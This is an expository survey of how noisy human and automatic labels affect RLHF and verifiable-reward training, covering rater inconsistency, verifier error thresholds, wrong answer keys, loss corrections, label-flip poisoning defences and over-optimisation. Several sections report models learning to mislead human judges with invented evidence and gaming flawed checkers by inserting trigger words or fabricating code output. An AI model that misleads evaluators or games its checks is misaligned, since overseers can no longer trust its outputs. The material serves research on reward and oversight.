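Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion about. On some political issues, the answers the same person gave months apart varied almost at random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in PRISM and *PluriHarms*, which both use rating scales of about 100 points. They used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

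| | PRISM | *PluriHarms* |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rate per person | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates depend heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check with about 44,000 PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent. Similar prompts can also deserve different ratings, so an inconsistent pair isn't necessarily a labeling error. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had matching responses, so in the other 71 the person was scoring two different texts. In *PluriHarms*, 392 of the 673 observations come from prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues themselves thought should get different scores, such as a mild and a graphic description of cruelty to a cat.

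The three pairs of prompts judged equivalent give a better estimate of inconsistency. Within a pair, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a score of 0 to a reworded version.

Two of these pairs show that averaging works when individual changes cancel out. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes largely cancelled out and the average moved by 1.1 points. For the reactor prompts, 24% changed their score that much and the average moved by 14.9 points. Most of the large changes must have gone in the same direction, so more raters would not have removed the difference.

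The clearest cases of people rating without a real opinion come from PRISM, where 44 of the inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of them to the lack of any real preference, including a standard reply to "Hello" that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. They classified 14 as preferences formed on the spot and four as confusion or inattention. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations, and because they examined only inconsistent pairs, the counts don't show how common such answers are overall.

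### Removing the least consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how inconsistent each *PluriHarms* rater was within themes such as privacy or self-harm:

```
inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme
              / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings
```

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, though the paper's abstract presents the 13.2-point gap as the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

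The paper also reports that this filtering reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The figure appears to come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The paper doesn't explain how it gets 18.6% from these counts.

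The choice of raters clearly affects the verdicts, but this does not show that filtering out inconsistent raters makes the verdicts better. A person who gives every prompt in a theme the same high score counts as more consistent than one who separates mild prompts from severe ones, so filtering could remove some of the more discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

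Age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a team can't solve the problem by recruiting different annotators. The study's main suggestion is to repeat at least 15 to 20 questions per annotator. This adds little to the cost of a large project, but 20 repeats would use 40% of a budget of fifty labels.

People may also hold the preferences they report only weakly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 crowdworkers to choose between pairs of responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the rejected response as their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One person had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate" although it was factually wrong.

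The swap came after the choice, so the experiment does not show that the original labels were wrong. Some people may simply have forgotten what they read. The result is still a reason to be cautious about explanations collected after a choice, which a team might otherwise use to write a rubric. Experts avoid this problem if they write their critiques while reading the text, before giving a score.

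### A model of the rater

The standard model of a rater, called Boltzmann rationality, adds a rationality parameter β to the Bradley–Terry formula:

```
P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-β × (rA - rB)))
```

With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and with a very large β they almost always choose the better option. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1.

If all the comparisons come from people with the same β, assuming the wrong value stretches or shrinks all the estimated reward gaps equally and leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. If β varies between raters, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 1.5. A careful rater with β = 2 compares A with B and picks A 88% of the time. A careless one with β = 0.5 compares C with B and picks C 68% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both estimates A's lead over B as 2 and C's as only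 0.75, so it ranks A above C. More labels of the same kind make it more confident in the wrong ranking. Having both raters judge some of the same pairs would reveal the difference between them.

A bias that all raters share changes the learned reward. If they all value an assured tone as much as one extra point of quality, the learner adds that point to the reward of every assured answer. No value of β can correct this, because β only scales the differences between rewards. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this with simulated raters who had typical human biases. Estimating β from the feedback helped, but could not always make up for a systematic bias.

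*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulation that wrongly assuming a person is Boltzmann-rational harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person saw both infers that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the larger one. A learner that models the short sight would avoid this mistake. Some irrational behaviour even makes rewards easier to infer if the learner models it correctly.

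*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under several simulated biases, small errors in the model of the rater led to only small errors in the inferred reward when certain conditions held. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) uses a model that allows for a person repeatedly making the same mistake, and it predicted people's behaviour better than Boltzmann rationality did.

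### Real and simulated raters

Most experiments on reducing the number of labels needed use simulated raters that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Like real people, these raters are less consistent on close choices. But the formula doesn't account for wording or whether people read or hear a response, both of which changed real people's ratings. It also doesn't allow for a person's standards changing over time. A method that needs few simulated labels may therefore need more labels from people, and simulations with only random errors don't show how well the method handles errors that raters share.

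Language model raters can introduce their own biases. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, AI raters scored the written PRISM responses about 10 points higher than the original participants did, whereas new human readers gave almost the same scores as the participants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model judge agreed with users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. It also chose the personalised response much more often than the users did, so a policy trained on its labels would probably personalise too much.

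### When the task is too hard for the rater

Systematic errors matter most when training rewards outputs that exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on proxies for human approval, then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and access to the story. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

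| Task and training reward | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised overall approval by 6 to 14 points but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct. With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than chance on questions. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented evidence that was more convincing than before. Its programs were harder to read and often passed all the students' tests despite being wrong. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on programs from before training, so a lack of effort does not explain their errors.

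Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce the training, and their results raise serious doubts about the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the reward models for the question task were not given the story, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. The training code also cut the stories from several thousand tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the shortened versions did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore still learn to be persuasive but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

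Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer policy that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer policy but again withheld the missing information, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

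*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. The programming result is still untested, although the critique found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems too. In a reply published with it, Wen's team defended the design, arguing that such truncation is common in practice and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long document.

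The human results still show that people approve many wrong answers when a model has learned to sound convincing. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such a model, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that it can. After RLHF, more than 80% of an assistant's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, yet empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also became more common.

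More raters under the same time limit would probably make many of the same mistakes. The correct answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so for tasks like this a few careful labels can be more useful than many quick ones.

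## What wrong labels do to training, and what corrections recover

A policy can learn from labels that contain many mistakes, as long as the mistakes are random and correct outputs still earn rewards more often than wrong ones. Such errors mostly slow training down. Errors that recur every time the same question comes up do more damage, because extra rollouts reinforce them. Most corrections for noisy rewards and comparisons need an estimate of how often the labels are wrong, and tens of labels are too few to provide one.

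### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a threshold for GRPO with pass/fail rewards. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that earn a reward, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that earn one. What matters is the difference between them:

```
J = TPR - FPR
```

J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a checker that rewards wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

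Suppose that the policy gives a bad output to some prompt with probability p. The derivation has four steps:

1. The average reward for the prompt is q = TPR - J × p, because correct outputs earn TPR on average and bad ones earn FPR.
2. The rewards have a standard deviation of σ = sqrt(q × (1 - q)), so the average advantage of a correct output is higher than that of a bad one by J/σ.
3. The update lowers the log-odds of a bad output by this gap times p(1 - p), since training needs both kinds of output to compare.
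4. A change in the log-odds changes p itself by a further factor of p(1 - p).

Together these give the equation for the share of bad outputs:

```
rate of change of p = -(learning rate) × (J / σ) × p² × (1 - p)²
```

Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, the bad outputs die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, the bad outputs take over. Nothing changes when p is exactly 1, which fits the finding that a model learns nothing from a puzzle it never solves.

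A checker that rewards 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. When half the outputs are wrong, q is 0.55 and σ is 0.497, so J/σ is 1.01. A perfect checker would give 1/0.5 = 2, so learning runs at about half speed. Rad and colleagues conclude that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, but by the same arithmetic the increase is larger on very hard and very easy prompts.

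| Share of bad outputs | J/σ, perfect checker | J/σ, rates of 0.8 and 0.3 | Speed compared with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.05 | 31% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.15 | 35% |

To test the threshold, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts of the test programs at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the average of five runs after 1,410 steps.

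| J | FPR | Share of correct outputs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| -0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction matched the prediction, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed almost all of the model's ability. With J at 0.3, rewarding wrong outputs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The equation helps explain this. If every problem started with a 12.8% pass rate, J/σ would be 1.56 for the checker whose only errors are rejecting correct outputs and 0.68 for the one whose only errors are rewarding wrong ones. When most outputs are wrong, false positives far outnumber false negatives and add more variance to the rewards.

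Rad and colleagues also argue that noise changes the rate of learning but not its final result. Their experiment does not settle this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended. In their theory, the claim holds only without a penalty for drifting from a reference model. With such a penalty, training eventually reaches a point where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J leaves a larger share of bad outputs at that point.

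### How many random errors training can take

Several experiments confirm that training can work despite a high rate of random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and inverted all the test results for some groups of rollouts, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. Late in training, the average validation score was within one point of the error-free score when 20% of groups were inverted, and about two points below it when 30% were. At the 20% rate, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a real loss of two points would be easy to miss.

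Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. Over many groups, the expected advantage is the true one multiplied by

```
1 - 2 × (share of groups inverted)
```

which is 0.6 at the 20% rate. The update still points in the right direction on average but is weaker.

Scattered errors lower the score more than errors that invert a whole group of rollouts. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of the results for individual rollouts or individual tests, the best score fell by about 3 to 5 points, although they ran most of these versions only once or twice. A likely reason is that a scattered error affects training even when all eight rollouts in a group fail. A single false positive in such a group gives a wrong rollout an advantage of +2.65, whereas inverting the whole group makes all eight rewards equal, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. With 10% of rollouts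 flipped, 57% of all-wrong groups would contain at least one false positive.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty reward checks and find that models differ in how much error they tolerate. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were inverted, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, in the same study, collapsed when 30% were inverted, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

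### Answer keys that are always wrong

Some researchers have made the stronger claim that a model can learn from answers that are all wrong. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own incorrect answers as the answer key. The model's MATH500 accuracy came within 5% of what it reached with correct answers.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these "incorrect" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised the same answer in a different form. They then cleaned the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a program and a second model looked for matches, and the researchers inspected samples by hand until they found no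 errors in a batch of 100. They removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems paired with wrong answers.

Training on the cleaned set of wrong answers gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct answers, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than a format-only reward, which is given for any boxed answer. Zhu and Kang found that every share of wrong answers they tested lowered accuracy, and that the drop grew steadily from an average of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

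They also tried five algorithms meant to make training more stable or less biased, with half of the answer keys wrong. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct answers. One of the five explicitly corrects for label errors, and it failed even when given the true error rate.

Mistakes by human annotators had a similar effect. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each with a query that is supposed to retrieve the answer. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training examples and found mistakes in 372. One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals. Since 600 examples is a small set for this field, a few weeks of careful checking may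 help more than a new algorithm.

### Can both results be right?

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these findings by pointing out that they concern different kinds of error. A checker that makes random mistakes may reject a correct answer once and accept it the next time, while a checker using a wrong answer key rejects it every time.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 50% of rollouts, gives one particular wrong answer in 20%, and makes various other mistakes in the remaining 30%. If the answer key contains that wrong answer, no correct output earns a reward, but 40% of the wrong outputs do, so J is -0.4 on this problem. A checker that flips 30% of its verdicts at random has a J of +0.4. More rollouts average out the random flips, but when the key is wrong, they only make its answer more common.

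If this explanation is right, the damage from wrong keys should build up over time, and there is good evidence that it does. Zhu and Kang's model improved for about 200 steps on the all-wrong keys and then got worse, while the model with correct keys was still improving. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half of the keys wrong and tracked how often its most common answer was truly correct. At first this rate rose equally fast on problems with right and wrong keys, but later it kept rising on those with right keys and lagged on those with wrong keys.

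The early phase shows that errors on different problems can partly average out, because learning to solve one problem helps with others. Yang and colleagues derive a limit on the share of wrong keys for which this help wins:

```
limit = c × G_right / (c × G_right + G_wrong)
```

Here c measures how strongly training on one problem carries over to another, and the two G terms are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with right and wrong keys. If those sizes are equal and c is 0.5, the limit is one-third. The limit changes with these values, so no fixed error rate is safe for every model and dataset.

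A wrong key should also do less harm if the model never produces its answer, because every rollout then fails and J is zero. Yang and colleagues tested this with 800 problems, replacing some keys with text the model was unlikely ever to write. The average score on six maths benchmarks was 24.8% before training, 44.5% after training with 10% of the keys replaced, and 36.1% with half replaced. The model still learned, as predicted, but losing 320 of the 720 usable labels lowered the score by 8.4 points, which is a lot considering how well some models learn from a single problem.

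Zhu and Kang's model did better than the base model on the first attempt even when every key was drawn from the model's own mistakes. J is negative on every problem in that case, so accuracy should have fallen below the base model's. When the keys were random whole numbers, which the model would rarely produce, accuracy did fall 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model's, although J was close to zero.

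Formatting probably explains the first half of this, because even a wrong key rewards only properly formatted answers. It also explained much of the gain from training on one problem. Formatting mattered less when the model had several attempts per problem, and the model trained on wrong keys then solved up to 6.1 points fewer problems than the base model. With random numbers, a rollout earns a reward only if it matches by luck, so training may have taught the model to guess. J on a single problem predicts how the answers to that problem change, but not what the model learns about writing answers in general.

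Yang and colleagues use the early phase to repair labels during training. Their method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of the rollouts has been rising and it has also been the most common answer throughout training. With half of the labels replaced by unlikely text, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as with only 10% replaced. The average gain over all error rates was 3.6 to 3.9 points. The method is a form of majority voting, so it depends on the correct answer being more likely than the wrong one at the start.

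### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, even though J is exactly zero for random rewards and the policy should only drift. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues suggested that the cap on how far each update can shift a probability favours what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes most of the improvement to memorised test problems and the prompt template. The untrained model scored much better without the template than with it, and training mostly closed that gap. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that its own training data overlapped with Qwen's, and argues that random rewards mainly change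 how varied the outputs are. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the model improved on the same few questions from a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned a format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* provides the most striking evidence that such training can bring out an existing skill. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of the problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The model saw no mathematics and got no information about which answers were right, so it must already have had the skill. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to Qwen's training data.

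An improvement after training on a few labels is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the labels. A team can check by repeating the training with random rewards and again with format-only rewards, which need no labels beyond those in the test set.

### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

A checker's J can change as the policy changes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker with one deliberate flaw at a time. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid that format, and the flaw only delayed training. When a checker rejected everything written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

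Checker flaws that let wrong answers through were more dangerous. When any output containing "Certainly" earned a reward, the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the average true advantage that outputs containing the word had before training. Rewarding a word also reinforced everything else in the outputs that contained it, and those outputs were usually sound for "Certainly" and usually wrong for "python". The initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

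This may explain why a judge that is right most of the time can still make a policy worse. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. An 81% judge that was equally accurate on right and wrong answers would have a J of 0.62, well above the threshold, so the actual judge's errors were probably of a kind that the policy could learn to cause.

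When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth step, the model trained with "Certainly" recovered most of what it had lost. The "python" case needed one on every second step.

### Correcting rewards for a known error rate

If the error rates are known and random, a simple correction gives the right reward on average:

```
corrected reward = (observed reward - FPR) / J
```

If 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0, the correction changes each 1 to 1.4 and each 0 to -0.6. The corrected reward then averages 0.8 × 1.4 - 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones.

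In GRPO, this correction has no effect by itself. Subtracting the group mean removes the FPR and dividing by the standard deviation removes J, so the advantages are unchanged. Methods that correct for errors therefore act after this step, where a constant factor has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points for one such method with a real checker, and up to 6.7 points for another with reward models. Nobody has tested either method on errors that the policy can learn to cause.

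### Correcting comparisons for flipped labels

Comparisons have a similar correction. Let L be the ordinary loss on a comparison as the person labelled it, and L' the loss if the label were reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is flipped at random with a known probability ε, and train on

```
corrected loss = ( (1 - ε) × L - ε × L' ) / (1 - 2ε)
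```

At an error rate of 25%, this is 1.5L - 0.5L'. Suppose the model gives the truly better response a lead of 1. The ordinary loss is then 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one, while the corrected loss is -0.19 for a correct label and 1.81 for a flipped one. Since three-quarters of the labels are correct, the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

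The price is variance. Flipped labels give the ordinary loss a variance of ε(1 - ε)(L - L')², which is 0.19 in this example. The correction divides that by (1 - 2ε)², and the variance becomes 0.75, four times as large. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned policy is at most of the order of

```
1 / (1 - 2ε) × sqrt(d / n)
```

for d features and n comparisons, under assumptions that include good coverage. An error rate of 25% doubles this bound, so it takes four times as many labels to reach the same guarantee. Fifty such labels are worth about twelve clean ones. The correction removes the bias but cannot recover the lost information.

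Correcting the loss for flipped labels may not improve the ranking of responses. When every label is equally likely to be flipped, the flips shrink the estimated gap between two responses but leave the better one ahead. However, Chowdhury and colleagues found that their corrected loss beat ordinary DPO and other variants on film-review and chatbot data with artificially flipped labels. Ordinary DPO lost much of its performance when the flip rate was high.

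Having few labels adds another risk, because a large model can memorise fifty comparisons. As it grows more confident in a memorised label, L approaches zero while L' grows without limit, so the corrected loss keeps falling, even if the label is wrong. The proof avoids this by limiting the size of the model's weights, and a team would need a similar limit in practice.

### When some labels are more doubtful than others

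A single error rate is unrealistic, because people make more mistakes on long or closely matched responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each comparison its own flip probability. They predict it from the lengths of the two responses, how likely the model finds their text, and how far apart the model's implied rewards are. The loss is then

```
loss = -ln( (1 - ε) × P + ε × (1 - P) )
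```

where P is the model's probability for the labelled choice and ε is the flip probability for that comparison. Training first fits the flip predictor, using what the language model has learned early on, and then updates the two in turn.

This loss and the unbiased loss treat surprising labels very differently. The table shows how strongly a label affects the model when ε is 25%.

| Model's probability for the labelled choice | Ordinary loss | Unbiased loss | Loss of Xu and colleagues |
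|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.15 |

If the model gives the labelled choice only a 10% chance, that label has little effect on training under the third loss. This protects well against wrong labels once the model's predictions are reliable. After only a few labels, the predictions are not yet reliable, and the label that has little effect may be the one that would have corrected them. If the estimated ε is above 50%, training can push the model towards the opposite choice.

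Filtering goes further and removes doubtful labels. Some methods drop comparisons with a high loss, and others train a second network to recognise false ones. Suppose a filter could catch 70% of the wrong labels while discarding only 15% of the correct ones. From fifty labels with a 25% error rate, it would keep about 36 with an error rate of 10.5%, and the information in them would rise from 9.4 bits to about 18. A separate source of evidence, such as a careful second reading, can supply the extra bits, but a filter that relies on the reward model's own predictions mostly removes labels that contradict those predictions.

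### Voting within a batch

A learner that keeps only the reward functions consistent with every answer so far is efficient when all the answers are correct, but a single wrong answer makes it permanently discard the true reward function. With a 25% error rate, the chance that ten answers contain no error is under 6%.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a reward function only if it agrees with enough of the human answers in a batch. The user sets the largest share of answers that might be false. If that share is 30% and a batch has ten answers, the reward function must agree with at least seven. In simulated robot tasks, the method matched the best existing methods when all answers were correct and did much better when many were false.

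The setting matters a lot for a team with fifty labels in five batches of ten. The table compares the true reward function with an unrelated one that has a 50% chance of agreeing with each answer, when each answer has a 25% chance of being false.

| Agreement required | Chance that the true function survives all five batches | Chance that an unrelated one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Less than 1 in a million | Almost zero |
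| 7 of 10 | 28% | 0.015% |
| 5 of 10 | 91% | 9% |

A strict setting usually discards the true function, while a lenient one keeps 9% of the unrelated functions, which would be more than 90,000 out of a million candidates.

### Deliberate flips

An attacker who wants to steer a policy flips the labels with the most effect rather than random ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that, for a simple class of policies, the effect of a flip on the DPO update depends only on how different the two responses are, not on which one the label favours, and stays the same throughout training. A defender can therefore calculate this effect in advance, without knowing which labels are false.

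Their method takes an upper limit K on the number of flipped labels and removes the K comparisons whose reversal would matter most. A softer version gives them less weight. The guarantee covers any attack of up to K flips. But the method also discards good data, because it removes comparisons between very different responses, which are often the most useful for training. With fifty comparisons and K set to 5, it would remove the five with the strongest contrast. If nobody has attacked the data, the removal only introduces bias. The researchers found that outright removal helped most when the attack concentrated on high-contrast pairs.

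### One label each, or three votes on fewer items

A team that can afford thirty labels could label thirty comparisons once, or ten comparisons three times and take the majority. If each label is wrong 25% of the time, independently, a majority of three is wrong with probability

```
3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156
```

or about 16%.

| | 30 comparisons, one label each | 10 comparisons, majority of three |
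|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 25% | 16% |
| Total information | 5.7 bits | 3.7 bits |
| Equivalent clean labels, from the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues | 7.5 | 4.7 |

Single labels are better by both measures, because a third opinion on one pair usually adds less than a first opinion on a new pair. Recording whether the vote was three to none or two to one raises the second option to 4.5 bits, still less than single labels provide. The calculation assumes that new pairs are as easy to obtain as new opinions.

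For reference answers, by contrast, having three people solve each of ten problems would be better than having one person solve each of thirty. With a 25% error rate, the thirty problems would include seven or eight wrong keys, each of which pushes the policy the wrong way whenever the policy produces that answer. If the model already has the skill, it can learn nearly as much from a few problems as from many. Wrong answers to a maths problem rarely coincide, so if two people agree they are almost certainly right. With the same error rate, at least two of the three people would get the right answer on 84% of the problems, and the team could drop the rest.

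### Why fifty labels cannot reveal the error rate

The corrected losses need a value for ε. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation: training with several values and keeping the one whose model best predicts held-back labels. With fifty labels, a team might hold back ten. If a model has a 75% chance of predicting each one correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 14 points, which is far too large to tell whether 15% or 30% is the better value of ε. The held-back labels also contain errors.

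Asking people the same questions twice measures the error rate more directly. If the team uses all fifty labels on 25 comparisons and the true error rate is 25%, the two answers should differ 37.5% of the time. The 95% interval for that figure would run from about 18% to 56%. The lower end corresponds to an error rate of 10%. The upper end exceeds 50%, the most disagreement that independent errors can produce, so the data would also be consistent with people answering at random. The factor 1/(1 - 2ε) could then be anything from 1.3 to infinity.

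Even many more single labels would not distinguish mistakes from close calls. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, A may be better by 1 point under the Bradley–Terry model with no mistakes, or far better with 27% of the labels flipped. Telling which is true requires pairs whose true order is obvious or known from another source. Predicting a separate flip rate for each comparison, as Xu and colleagues do, adds at least six more numbers to estimate.

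The sign of J is easier to establish. Suppose experts carefully check 25 correct and 25 wrong outputs, and find that an automatic grader rewards 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The estimate of J is 0.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.74. That is enough to be fairly confident that J is positive for outputs like these, but not to correct the grader's rewards accurately. If only five of the fifty outputs were correct, the interval would widen to between 0.12 and 0.88.

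## Over-optimisation, and the labels needed to detect it

Even if all fifty labels in a training set are correct, a reward model trained on them can still push the policy toward bad outputs. Many reward functions fit the same fifty labels, and they differ most on outputs unlike those that people judged. Training moves the policy toward the outputs that the fitted function scores highest, which are often ones it scores too high. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Detecting it also requires human labels, often more than a small training set contains.

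### Many rewards fit the same labels

Suppose that people value accuracy in an answer and mildly dislike length:

```
true reward = 1.5 × accuracy - 0.5 × length
```

In every labelled pair, however, the more accurate answer is also the longer one, by one unit of each. The true gap is 1 point, so people pick the better answer 73% of the time. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict exactly the same thing. Standard fitting methods prefer small weights, so they would split the total evenly:

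```
fitted reward = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × length
```

| Answer | Accuracy | Length | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the starting policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More accurate and longer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Very accurate and short | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Heavily padded | 1 | 4 | -0.5 | 2.5 |

Early training improves the policy, because the first answers it shifts toward are both longer and more accurate. Later training favours the padded answer, which is worse than what the policy wrote at the start. More labels of the original kind would only confirm that the weights add up to 1. A comparison between the padded answer and the short one would be much more useful, because the true weights give a 97% chance that a person picks the short answer and the fitted weights give only 18%. But the team is unlikely to collect that comparison until the policy starts writing padded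 answers.

The two features are less correlated in real data, but fifty labels may still not be enough to separate them. Suppose the more accurate answer is the shorter one in five of the fifty pairs. On those five, the evenly split weights predict that people choose the accurate answer 50% of the time, while the true weights predict 88%. If people choose it four times out of five, that is only weak evidence against the even split, which would produce at least four such choices 19% of the time.

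In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models trained on the same labels can differ. They trained 25 models of each size, changing only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. The models' accuracies on held-out human comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor guide to which outputs training will favour.

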